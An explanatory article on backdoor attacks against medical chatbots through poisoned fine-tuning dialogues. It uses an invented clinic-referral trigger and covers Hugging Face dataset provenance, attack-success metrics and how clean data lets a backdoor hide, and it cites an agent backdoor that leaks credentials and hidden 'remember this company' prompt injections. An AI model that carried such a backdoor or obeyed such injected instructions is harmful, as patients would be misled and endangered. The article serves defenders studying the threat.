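# Backdoor attacks on medical chatbots through poisoned dialogue data

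## Medical chatbots, training data and backdoors

In a backdoor attack on a medical chatbot, an attacker tampers with the conversations used to train it. The chatbot then answers most questions normally, but when a certain word or subject comes up, it gives an answer the attacker chose, such as the name of a clinic or a drug. Patients who type the word don't know that it triggers this answer. The hospital or company running the chatbot usually doesn't know either, because the attacker added records to the data the developer trained on, without breaking into the operator's computers.

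More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's own count in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Research on backdoors in medical chatbots has mostly dealt with much smaller systems, which hospitals and developers can assemble from freely available parts.

### How a medical chatbot comes about

A medical chatbot starts as a general language model, a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a given text. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, hold everything it has learned. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further.

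Such a model can write fluently about glaucoma, but it may not conduct a consultation as a doctor would, by asking how long the symptom has lasted and judging when to send someone to hospital. Developers teach it to do this by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, in this case conversations between patients and doctors. For each example, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the doctor's actual reply more probable, given the conversation up to that point. The procedure does not check whether the reply was good, so the model learns the doctor's medical judgement, politeness and habit of recommending a nearby colleague all in the same way. Developers rarely write the conversations themselves. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) describes dialogue models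 whose training data comes from online platforms and recruited crowdworkers.

Hospitals run their own chatbots instead of renting access to a stronger commercial model mostly because of patients' data. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) describes institutions that hold electronic health records and want the model on their own premises, so that the records never leave the building and nobody else controls how the model behaves. Most of these institutions can't build a model from scratch, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes, so they adapt an open model.

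Developers can adapt the base model with little computing power by training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. For example, a square block of weights measuring 2,048 by 2,048 contains about 4.2 million numbers. Instead of changing that block, the developer trains two thin matrices, one 2,048 by 16 and the other 16 by 2,048, and adds their product to it. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, under 2% as many as the block. The finished adapter is a separate file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the base model.

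The developer then deploys the model behind a chat window, often with standing instructions that the patient never sees. The weights normally stay fixed after this, so whatever the model learned in fine-tuning is there for every patient until someone retrains or replaces it.

### An invented eye consultation

In a hypothetical training record, a 58-year-old woman writes that since yesterday she has seen flashes of light and a shower of dark specks in her left eye, without pain. The doctor replies that this is often harmless ageing of the gel inside the eye but can also mean a torn retina, so an eye doctor should examine her today. The doctor adds that she should go straight to an emergency department if a shadow starts to spread across her sight. A model trained on thousands of clean records like this one learns to reply in the same manner.

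Suppose an attacker has slipped poisoned dialogues into the data. These are training conversations in which the doctor's reply serves the attacker, who in this example works for the Larkfield Eye Centre, also an invented business. When a patient asks the finished chatbot about a swollen knee, it gives the usual advice about rest, ice and when to see a doctor, much as a model trained on clean data would. Another patient describes flashes and specks. The chatbot correctly explains the gel and the possible tear, and urges a prompt examination. It then adds that the Larkfield Eye Centre specialises in this problem and offers a booking link.

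A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a certain pattern appears in the input. The trigger is the word, phrase or subject that activates the behaviour, in this example the subject of eyes. Afane and colleagues tried a similar attack on small chatbots, with words about vision as the trigger.

Every medical statement in the Larkfield reply is true, but a patient with a torn retina may lose the sight of that eye if Larkfield's first free appointment is nine days away. She triggered the backdoor herself by describing her symptoms. Xia and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of the threat they study that ordinary users can trigger the backdoor with everyday words, without the attacker taking part in the conversation.

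### Backdoors, untriggered poisoning and prompt injection

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is one possible result. An attacker could also poison a model without a trigger, for example by teaching it that a dangerous drug is safe in pregnancy, which it would then repeat to everyone who asked. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a very small amount of medical misinformation had this kind of effect.

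Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, say that a backdoor is harder to notice than ordinary data poisoning, because ordinary poisoning lowers a model's performance on normal inputs and a backdoor does not. That seems right for poison meant to make a model worse across the board. It is less convincing for a handful of false medical claims, since Goh and colleagues observe that models trained on poisoned data can score about as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks. The distinction between the two attacks is also less sharp than their definitions suggest, because a backdoor's trigger can be a whole subject, such as eyes, as well as a rare phrase. A tester could ask a thousand sensible questions without using the rare phrase, but any tester who covers eyes will set off the backdoor, and the difficulty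 is then recognising that the answer is suspicious.

Prompt injection is a different kind of attack that takes place while the model is in use and does not change its weights. The attacker inserts text into the conversation, perhaps through a web page that the model reads or malicious code in the patient's browser, and the model treats that text as instructions. Without the inserted text, the same model answers normally.

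The best-known medical result on prompt injection comes from a Korean team's paper, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025). The team ran 216 simulated consultations with commercial models, half of them controls with nothing injected. The attack succeeded in 102 of the other 108, a rate of 94.4%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), which brought the study to a wider public in January, gave that percentage alongside the full 216, although it applies only to the 108 consultations with injections. The rate is alarming, but it does not measure how easily someone could plant a backdoor in the same models.

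The distinction matters most when something has gone wrong. Goh and colleagues sort threats by whether they arise before or after deployment, and they warn that staff can mistake a flaw planted before deployment for an attack in progress. A hospital that found its chatbot pushing Larkfield might search its web traffic for injected text and find none, because the cause would be in the weights. Someone with access to a model's weights can also plant such a flaw without poisoned dialogues, by editing the weights directly before passing the model on.

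### Attack success, false triggers and clean performance

Studies of backdoors report a few standard quantities, which an invented test can illustrate. A team compares two chatbots, one trained on clean records and the other on the same records with poisoned dialogues mixed in. The team asks each chatbot 200 questions about eyes and 800 about other complaints. It then counts the answers that name Larkfield and has doctors judge whether the answers to the 800 other questions are acceptable.

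| | Trained on clean data | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Eye questions (trigger present) | 200 | 200 |
| Answers to these that name Larkfield | 0 | 180 |
| Other questions (no trigger) | 800 | 800 |
| Answers to these that name Larkfield | 0 | 8 |
| Answers to these that doctors accept | 712 | 704 |

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's answer, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce that answer, here 8 of 800, or 1%. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. The backdoored model scores 88% and the clean model 89%, a difference well within chance variation for a test this size.

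An attacker wants a high success rate, a false-trigger rate near zero and unchanged clean performance, a combination that makes the backdoor hard to detect by testing. With the invented numbers, someone who asks the backdoored chatbot 50 questions, none of them about eyes, has about a 40% chance of seeing Larkfield's name at least once, and if it does appear, it will look like a fluke.

These rates depend on definitions that each study sets for itself, so a 90% in one paper may not be comparable to a 90% in another. One study might count an answer as a success only if it names the clinic, while another might also count a general nudge towards private eye care. The definition of the trigger matters too. Suppose a patient writes that he is keeping an eye on his blood pressure, and the chatbot's answer names Larkfield. That answer is a success for the attacker if the trigger is the word "eye",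 but a false trigger if the trigger is the subject of eye care.

The same caution applies to the poisoning share, the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. If 1,000 training dialogues contain ten doctor's replies each, and 50 of those dialogues have one poisoned reply, the share is 5% of dialogues but 0.5% of turns. The share of tokens is usually smaller still if the attacker's message takes up only part of the reply. Xia and colleagues, for example, report the share of turns.

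### From image labels to written advice

The first backdoor attacks targeted image classifiers. In 2017, *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, and a separate paper by Chen and colleagues showed that a classifier could learn to assign a chosen label to any picture containing a particular pattern. In 2021, Joe and colleagues applied the idea to health records, in what they believed was the first attack of its kind. Using the intensive-care records of about 21,000 patients, they attacked models that use 17 measurements taken over 48 hours, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, to predict whether a patient will die. With less than 5% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average across three types of model, and performance on clean records hardly changed.

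Three years later, *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) did the same to models that predict death from doctors' and nurses' notes. The attack success rate was 88% to 91% on four models. Clean performance, measured as the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, stayed close to that of the untouched versions. One backdoored model scored 0.77, compared with 0.76 for its untouched version, and another scored 0.79 in both versions.

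In *BadCLM*, Lyu and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the data, so their attacker resembles someone who hands over a finished model more than someone who contributes records to another person's project. Only 359 of the 3,107 hospital visits in their test set ended in death, so a program that always predicted survival would be right about 88% of the time. It would also "succeed" in every attempt to pass off a dying patient as a survivor, so a 90% success rate in that direction proves little without the corresponding rate for a backdoor-free model. The opposite attack, which makes survivors look as if they will die, also worked 90% of the time. That is considerably stronger evidence, because a tendency to predict survival couldn't explain it.

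In both experiments, the attacker had to get the trigger into the patient's record at the time of the prediction, which is a real obstacle in a hospital. The attacker doesn't have to do this when the trigger is something patients say anyway, as in later work on models that write whole answers, such as the chatbots of Afane and colleagues in 2025 and the counselling models of Xia and colleagues in 2026.

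Harm is also harder to detect when a model writes answers. A mortality classifier has two possible outputs, and the patient's outcome eventually shows which was correct, so a hospital that keeps track will at least see the errors accumulate. A chatbot's output is a paragraph, and the damage may lie in one plausible sentence, such as "The Larkfield Eye Centre specialises in this problem", which may even be true. A doctor who reviewed that one conversation would probably let it pass, because doctors do recommend clinics. Only someone who read many conversations side by side would notice that the recommendation never varied. Safety training doesn't help much either, because it mostly teaches a model to avoid overtly harmful output, and Afane and colleagues point out that steering patients to one clinic doesn't look like a safety violation.

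A chatbot's output also has a different reader. A mortality prediction goes to hospital staff, who have the patient in front of them and can disagree with it. A chatbot's recommendation can go straight to the patient, who asked because she did not know the answer. She may well reply, and the model's next answer will then build on its last. Xia and colleagues therefore argue that success on the first triggered answer is too narrow a measure, and that an attack should be judged by where the model leads the conversation afterwards.

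## How poisoned dialogues reach open medical models, and which models are exposed

To plant the Larkfield referral, an attacker first has to get poisoned dialogues into a developer's training data. Afane and colleagues mixed theirs into about 10,000 exchanges they had taken from a public dataset, so their experiment doesn't show how hard this would be for an outsider. The difficulty depends mostly on where the developer gets the conversations. Many developers download a public dataset, while others pay people to hold the conversations, have another model write them, or reuse what earlier patients typed. A developer can also skip the training and download a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned.

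### Tracing the AI-Medical-Chatbot dataset

The dataset in that experiment, AI-Medical-Chatbot, is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. The user ruslanmv posted it, and the change history of *ai-medical-chatbot* (2024) begins on 16 February 2024. Its description page, Hugging Face's *AI Medical Chatbot Dataset*, lists 256,916 records, each with a one-line description, a patient's message and a doctor's reply. The page labels the dataset experimental and doesn't give a licence or a source for the conversations.

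The dialogues in ruslanmv's *ai medical chatbot*, a Hugging Face dataset, very probably come from an older collection, *MedDialog*. For that collection, He, Chen and colleagues gathered 257,454 English consultations from 2008 to 2020 by automatically copying pages from icliniq.com and healthcaremagic.com, two websites where patients ask doctors questions. Both datasets give each consultation a description, one message from the patient and one from the doctor, and their totals differ by only 538. One doctor in *ai medical chatbot* welcomes the patient to iCliniq, and doctors in a derived dataset on Hugging Face thank patients for using "HCM", short for HealthCareMagic. The link is still an inference, because ruslanmv's description doesn't mention MedDialog.

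If it is right, some useful information was lost along the way. MedDialog's Hugging Face page, *medical dialog*, includes a field for the web address of each conversation. A developer who doubts a record can compare it with the original page, if that page still exists. AI-Medical-Chatbot has no field for the web address, and no separate field for the doctor's name or the date.

The licence has a similar history. MedDialog's page assigns the copyright to the two websites, while ruslanmv's description page doesn't mention it. OpenMed, a project that published a cleaned version of the set in 2026, offers it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which it says it inherited from ruslanmv's release. That licence seems to conflict with the websites' copyright. A developer who relies on such a dubious licence has probably not traced the conversations back to their source, although the licence itself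 doesn't make the data dangerous.

The records show little sign of medical review. One question, about a pinched nerve root, appears at least four times. In OpenMed's derived data, someone asks about a boyfriend's fever after an appendix operation, but the doctor warns of complications after gallbladder surgery. Another message still contains a man's full name, telephone number and email address.

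The doctors' habit of referring patients elsewhere matters more to a defender. Many replies end with a line such as "For further information consult a neurologist online", followed by an arrow that was probably once a link to iCliniq's own consultation service. Some contain hardly anything else. A patient with an eye allergy that had lasted more than a year and a half received a greeting and a suggestion to consult an ophthalmologist online. OpenMed removed replies that were only referrals but kept longer ones that end with the same kind of line. It also kept an answer about mouth ulcers that sends the patient to a named dental clinic in Bangalore. The patient's son or daughter had asked for a good doctor there, so the answer may be honest. A reviewer who found a Larkfield referral in this data would have no obvious reason to single it out.

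### Who can change a public dataset

Anyone can propose changes to a Hugging Face dataset, but its owner decides whether to accept them into the main copy. The site keeps a public history of the files. An outsider who wanted to poison AI-Medical-Chatbot itself would have to either persuade its owner, ruslanmv, to accept the new records or take over the owner's account.

Publishing an altered copy is much easier. Rows that match AI-Medical-Chatbot already appear in another Hugging Face dataset under an unrelated name. The *Mistral AI Medical Dataset*, also on Hugging Face, has matching conversations in a format ready for training, and they still include the referral lines. There is no sign that anyone made these copies maliciously. But a developer who uses one has to trust both its maker and ruslanmv, and if ruslanmv corrected a bad record, the copies would still contain it.

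Developers can protect themselves against later tampering by recording which version they downloaded and comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the original was clean, and neither do earlier checks by the websites. In Healthcare Brew's *iCliniq founder and CEO on why AI should be seen as an ally in healthcare* (2023), the founder says specialists and a medical team review everything before it goes on the platform. Even if that includes each doctor's reply as well as the site's articles, the review happened before anyone copied the conversations, and it concerned whether the advice was fit to publish. A reviewer might reasonably approve ten answers that each recommend the same eye clinic if they arrived months apart.

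At least seven public model repositories on Hugging Face list AI-Medical-Chatbot as training data. The account ruslanmv posted four of them, *Medical-Llama3-8B-16bit*, *Medical-Llama3-8B-GGUF*, *Medical-Llama3-v2* and *llama3-8B-medical*. The first is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and the second is a compressed version of the first. The other three repositories are ChatBotExploit's *NeuraVelseAi*, mysticWandalizer's *bettter* and Jayvirtuous's *MedplusAI*. The description pages of *NeuraVelseAi* and *bettter* are empty, so a hospital could find out which dataset their makers named but not how they used it.

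Seven is a minimum, because uploaders don't have to name their data. Download counts are a poor guide to the real number. Hugging Face's counter for the dataset showed 28,500 at one point in 2024 and 1,660 later, and nobody knows how many downloads led to a trained model, or to one that patients use.

### The HealthCareMagic data behind ChatDoctor

ChatDoctor, a 2023 medical chatbot built on Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, popularized another set of consultations. Its makers released 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic, 10,000 from iCliniq and 5,000 that they generated with ChatGPT and a disease database, according to the project description that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

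Their description names the websites, which makes the origin clearer than for AI-Medical-Chatbot, but the files are on Google Drive, where an ordinary visitor can't see whether someone has replaced an earlier version. The two collections also draw on the same two websites, so a developer who combines them for variety may include some consultations twice. If a doctor on HealthCareMagic had spent years recommending a friend's clinic, the recommendations could appear in both. Comparing the collections would then make them look more trustworthy, because the same answers would appear in seemingly independent sources.

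### Hired contributors and machine-written conversations

Developers can buy new conversations instead of using old website data. The data vendor Defined.ai advertises *English Question-Answer pairs* from patients and physicians on an online platform created for the purpose. The pairs cover more than 80 specialties, and Defined.ai promotes them as raw and unstructured, which suits developers who want natural language.

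A buyer can ask how the vendor recruits its contributors, whether it verifies that they are doctors, and whether it records who wrote each reply. With that record, someone can compare all of one contributor's answers and notice whether they favour a particular clinic. The buyer still can't tell whether a physician who favours Larkfield thinks highly of it or owns part of it.

If 200 contributors write equal numbers of dialogues, each supplies 0.5% of them, and ten who work together supply 5%. Xia and colleagues take the risk of such collusion seriously in counselling data. Volunteers pose the same risk, and they have no contract or payment record. The page for LiGHT's open medical model, *Meditron3 8B*, invites clinicians to join an initiative called MOOVE. Clinical volunteers are probably the best people to judge such a model's answers, but any project that trains on its volunteers' answers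 or ratings should know who they are and where they work.

When a model writes the conversations, the person who runs it controls the instructions, the choice of model and any reference material, such as ChatDoctor's disease database. A developer who generates the data in-house can keep all of these and repeat part of the process later, but someone who downloads the data usually gets only the finished text. If the instructions or a backdoor in the generating model favoured a certain drug, the conversations would express that preference in fluent sentences that differ from one conversation to the next.

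ChatDoctor's release contains 115,000 conversations, of which 5,000 (4.3%) are machine-written. Afane and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 10% of their training data, so an attacker who controlled only the machine-written conversations would come close to the lowest share they tested. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with these conversations.

ChatDoctor keeps the generated conversations in a separate file, but *Doctor-AI* (Ojo, 2024) describes a corpus that combines real clinical dialogues with AI-generated ones. If the records in such a corpus aren't labeled by source, its users can't tell which came from a clinic and which from a model.

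### Chatbots that learn from their users

Most chatbots' weights stay fixed once patients are using them, but some operators periodically fine-tune a chatbot on its recent conversations because this costs less than commissioning new data. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied what malicious users could do to such a system in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. Their attacker has no access to the training process and only controls some user accounts, using automated agents to write the messages. The attacker supplies only the user's side of these conversations, which are a fraction of the total because ordinary people use the chatbot too.

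An attacker who controls only one side of a conversation can still poison these chatbots, because operators train them to imitate the human turns. Training them on their own replies would reinforce their mistakes. The attacker's replies can therefore become examples of what the chatbot should say. Weeks and colleagues used this to make chatbots abusive, either towards everyone or only when a trigger phrase appeared in the conversation.

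They found it harder to reach a high attack success rate with these triggers than in backdoor attacks on classifiers. Chatbots trained on conversations chosen to teach qualities such as empathy were also more resistant. But attackers who adapted their wording could evade filters for toxic language, even though the tests unrealistically assumed that the defender knew what kind of abuse to expect.

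The untriggered version of this attack has a real-world precedent. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day after users taught it to post offensive messages. Weeks and colleagues think people probably did this by hand.

Only part of this carries over to medicine. A medical chatbot that imitated its patients would learn to describe symptoms, so a sensible developer would instead retrain it on, perhaps, replies that doctors had corrected or patients had rated highly. An attacker with many accounts could still give high ratings to every answer that mentions Larkfield. The operator could look for new accounts or bursts of similar ratings, but couldn't tell whether an account that behaved like an ordinary patient's belonged to an attacker. A filter for toxic language wouldn't catch a polite referral. Operators can avoid the problem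 by not retraining on patients' conversations, if they don't need to.

### Downloaded models and adapters

Someone who publishes a finished model has more control than anyone who only contributes data, because the publisher chooses the training examples and procedure and can test a backdoor before releasing the model.

Many people publish medical LoRA adapters. *medical chatbot*, by younesgu, is an adapter for Llama 2 7B. Its author says it was trained on 275,000 real patient–doctor dialogues from Kaggle, another data-sharing website, and warns against using it for real diagnosis or treatment. AmareshHebbar's *medical ai model suite* contains several adapters, each for one narrow task, for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Attaching an adapter to its base model takes only a few lines of code.

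Neither author has given cause for suspicion, but a hospital that wants to know what an adapter learned must rely on the author's description, and some authors don't provide one. The maker of one medical model named its training dataset only after a user, AiModelsMarket, asked *What dataset did you used for fine tune the model?* The maker replied with a link and said nothing more about the data.

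Hospital staff might also misread Hugging Face's security labels. In the file list of ruslanmv's Medical-Llama3-v2, the word "Safe" appears beside the adapter's configuration file and the description page. The label means that an automatic scan found no malicious code. A file can pass that scan and still contain weights that make a model recommend Larkfield to everyone with an eye complaint, because weights are numbers and contain no code.

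A developer can confirm that a download matches the published file, see whether the author named the base model and the data, and test how the model behaves. But the download doesn't include the training dialogues, and the developer can't reconstruct them from the weights. Hospitals could reasonably refuse adapters whose authors won't supply the data, although this would rule out a large share of the available adapters.

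### Why small clinics seldom vet the data

Afane and colleagues cite privacy, control and cost as reasons to run a small model locally. They note that payments to an outside provider add up when many people use a chatbot. The hardware for a local model need not be expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes, and one with 8 billion takes up about 16. The most compact version of ruslanmv's medical Llama is 4.92 gigabytes, small enough for many ordinary laptops.

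Training can also be quick. Aman0026 reports in *ArogyaAI LLaMA3 8B* that fine-tuning an adapter on 1,705 medical questions and answers took just under 20 minutes on two high-end graphics processors. The adapter is meant to give prescription and diagnosis advice in seven Indian languages, combining conventional medicine, Ayurveda and homeopathy.

Checking the data takes far longer. At 30 seconds per record, one person would need about 2,140 hours to read AI-Medical-Chatbot, which is more than a year of full-time work. The 1,705 ArogyaAI examples would take about 14 hours, but the reader would have to know three medical traditions and possibly seven languages. A small clinic may have a doctor who understands the advice and a contractor who understands the software, but neither is likely to have a week to spend checking the data.

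Someone skimming a quarter of a million anonymous replies in two days could easily miss a clinic's name that appears slightly too often. A clinic with only two days to check its data would do better to use a smaller dataset from a known source. The training data would be less varied, and coverage of rare complaints would shrink most.

### Models of different sizes

Any open-weight model that people fine-tune on medical conversations is exposed, meaning that poisoned dialogues could reach it. This does not imply that anyone has poisoned the model or that an attack on it would work. So far, researchers have tested hidden referrals mainly on models that few hospitals would choose today.

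Afane and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, ranging from a little over 100 million parameters to about 1 billion. Two of the seven are GPT-2 models, which date from 2019. Many of the medical models and adapters on Hugging Face are built on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-7B, which are general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers have planted backdoors in models of this size using non-medical data, so having 7 billion parameters does not by itself protect a model.

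Several groups also publish models specifically for medicine. Google released MedGemma in 2025, in versions of 4 and 27 billion parameters, and updated the smaller one in January 2026. It intends MedGemma as a starting point for developers, who then add data that Google never sees. Baichuan, a Chinese company, published the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2 in 2025. LiGHT, the group behind Meditron3-8B, now points visitors to a newer model, Apertus-8B-MeditronFO. *MEDFIT-LLM-3B*, by Rao, Jaggi and Naidu, uses LoRA to adapt a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for healthcare chatbots. The paper describes its questions and answers as carefully curated, which is encouraging, but readers would need the data itself to verify this.

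| Models | How poisoned dialogues could reach them | Tested for hidden referrals? |
|---|---|---|
| **About 1 billion parameters or less:** SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, OPT-125M, DialoGPT small and medium, GPT-2 medium and large, Pythia-1B | A developer fine-tunes them on public consultations | Yes, all seven, by Afane and colleagues |
| **General models of 7 to 8 billion:** Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | A developer uses public consultations or downloads someone else's medical adapter | Apparently no published test |
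| **Medical models of 3 to 8 billion:** MEDFIT-LLM-3B, MedGemma 4B, Meditron3-8B, Apertus-8B-MeditronFO | Through their makers' own data, or when a hospital trains them further | Apparently no published test |
| **Larger medical models:** MedGemma 27B, Baichuan-M2 | The same, though further training costs more | Apparently no published test |

Nobody seems to have shown whether MedGemma resists poisoned dialogues, and this lack of evidence doesn't mean that it does. A hospital choosing between MedGemma and an anonymous 8-billion-parameter adapter still has reason to prefer MedGemma, because it knows who made the model and whom to ask about it. But this advantage shrinks once the hospital's own contractor fine-tunes MedGemma on a copy of AI-Medical-Chatbot.

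### Who would do this

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoored medical chatbot in real use. The reasons to take the threat seriously come from experiments and from what companies have already done by other means.

Afane and colleagues imagine a healthcare business that wants more patients, and a drug company that wants a diagnostic tool to favour the conditions its products treat. The second example closely resembles a real case. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, a maker of electronic health-record software, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, including a payment of nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted doctors to consider opioids during treatment. Practice Fusion had let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its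 alerts, set the conditions under which an alert appeared and in some cases draft its wording. The civil settlement covered thirteen such arrangements.

A backdoor would similarly let an advertiser show a message when the right patient comes along. But Practice Fusion owned the software and took part willingly, so no outsider had to break in. A chatbot's vendor might likewise sell recommendations, a possibility that most research on poisoned data leaves out. Checks on outside contributors would not prevent this.

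Companies have also begun to tamper with AI assistants directly. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described businesses that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant may then favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft found more than 50 of these requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. This is prompt injection, not data poisoning, and it affects only people who click, but it shows that ordinary businesses will try to manipulate an assistant's recommendations when the method is easy and the risk looks low. Poisoning a hospital's training data would take more effort, and a company caught doing it could expect a much harsher response.

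Some activists poison data to make unauthorised copying costly or to slow AI development, rather than to make money or send patients to a particular clinic. Since 2024, artists have been able to use Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, urges website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. Such text could end up in a medical dataset if the people building it copied pages from the open web without checking them.

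The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that the practice isn't widespread, since a whistleblower or an incriminating email would probably have exposed it by now. It is weaker evidence against isolated cases. In the Practice Fusion investigation, prosecutors could follow payments and contracts, and they had a written record of the conditions that triggered the alert. A hospital that suspected its chatbot would need the original training dialogues to make a similar case. For many models on Hugging Face, it would first have to ask whoever published the model which dialogues were used.

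## How fine-tuning ties a trigger to a chosen answer

Once poisoned dialogues are in a developer's training data, the developer's fine-tuning creates the backdoor without further action by the attacker. It does so through the same calculation that trains a chatbot to ask how long a symptom has lasted.

### The training objective

At each point in a recorded reply, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure takes the probability of the token that the doctor actually wrote and computes a penalty, which is the negative of its logarithm. The penalties for all the tokens in a reply add up to its loss:

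loss = −[log p(r₁ | c) + log p(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

Here c is the conversation so far, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the reply. Training reduces the average loss, which makes the recorded replies more probable. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form for models that write software, and counts only the tokens the model has to produce itself.

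Suppose a planted reply recommends the Larkfield Eye Centre, and the model initially gives the name "Larkfield" a probability of 1 in 1,000 at that point in the reply. The penalty is 6.9, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 90%, the penalty falls to 0.1. An honest doctor's advice to see an optometrist would have the same penalty at the same probability. The penalty doesn't depend on who wrote the reply, why they wrote it or whether the advice is good. A developer who wants to account for those things has to do so separately, for example by removing suspicious records before training.

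During fine-tuning, each example raises the score of the recorded token in proportion to one minus its current probability, so unlikely words get the strongest correction. A clinic's name with a probability of 0.1% gets a push of 0.999, while a word with a probability of 95% gets 0.05. If the rest of a planted reply is ordinary medical advice, the model mostly learns the referral to the clinic from that reply.

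### Why other answers barely change

The clean records confine the referral to eye questions. When a doctor answers a question about a knee without mentioning Larkfield, any probability the model gave to the name adds to the loss. The total loss is therefore lowest when the weights make the name likely after words about eyes and unlikely elsewhere. A language model can easily learn both because the patients' messages are different.

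Researchers can see some of this inside a model. Language models use attention, a mechanism that controls how much each token influences the processing of the others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) examines backdoored models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In clean reviews, parts of the attention mechanism concentrated on words that indicate sentiment, such as "brilliant". In reviews containing the trigger, they concentrated on the trigger instead, and removing those parts made the models classify more of these reviews correctly. A chatbot that writes whole paragraphs may work differently. Lyu's backdoored clinical models don't show whether it does, because the attacker deliberately trained their attention to concentrate on the trigger.

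*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clean data is needed to keep a backdoor from activating without its trigger. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands. When the date given to the agent fell in 2026, the backdoored version also sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The team counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. Of the 36 installed backdoors whose training data had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones had a rate that low. So the honest consultations that a developer adds to improve a medical chatbot also help to hide a backdoor, because they teach the chatbot not to give the attacker's chosen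 answer when the trigger is absent.

Theory also gives reason to expect that a small amount of poison does little general damage. When a model fits its clean data as well as it can, a small change to its weights barely raises its loss on that data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that under smooth conditions, a poisoning share ε shifts the weights in proportion to ε but raises the loss on clean data only in proportion to ε². Cutting the share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In the paper's training runs, the damage followed a power of the share of poisoned tokens, but the power wasn't a whole number, so the smooth theory is wrong in detail. The runs also planted no backdoors and used larger shares of poison than an attacker would.

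In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% whether the adapter was trained on no poisoned examples or on 50, which was enough for the backdoor to reach its full effect.

### How clean consultations dilute a common trigger

Suppose 500 training consultations contain the same words about eyes. In 300 of them a doctor answers honestly, and in the other 200 a planted reply names Larkfield. If q is the probability that the model names Larkfield after seeing those words, the part of the loss that depends on q is

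−[200 log q + 300 log(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q is 200/500, or 40%. A model with no other information would match the frequency in its data and name Larkfield to two patients in five. If the developer adds 1,700 clean consultations that contain the same words, the figure drops to 200/2,200, or about 9%. Adding 1,700 consultations about knees wouldn't change the figure, because they don't contain those words.

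If a trigger phrase is absent from the clean data, clean records don't dilute its link to the planted answer. The answer follows the phrase in all 200 cases, so the model's best estimate of the answer's probability after the phrase is 100%, even if the developer adds a million clean records without the phrase.

Real models depart from this arithmetic, partly because their replies can depend on other details in the message that distinguish the planted dialogues from the honest ones. If all the planted replies answered patients with flashes and specks, while most of the honest ones were about dry eyes, the model could name Larkfield to nearly everyone with flashes and almost nobody with dry eyes, rather than to 40% of each group.

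The result also depends on how the chatbot picks its words. Some chatbots always choose the most probable next token. The honest doctors' replies divide the remaining 60% among many different wordings, so a referral at 40% might be more probable than any of them and appear every time. At 9%, it might never appear. More clean data about eyes should still help, but a developer can't use the proportions to predict how much.

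The arithmetic also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, but in practice training stops earlier. In the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, the trigger date never appeared in a clean example, so in theory even a few poisoned examples should have been enough. However, no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who watches the loss during training, as most do, would have had no warning that an attack had succeeded.

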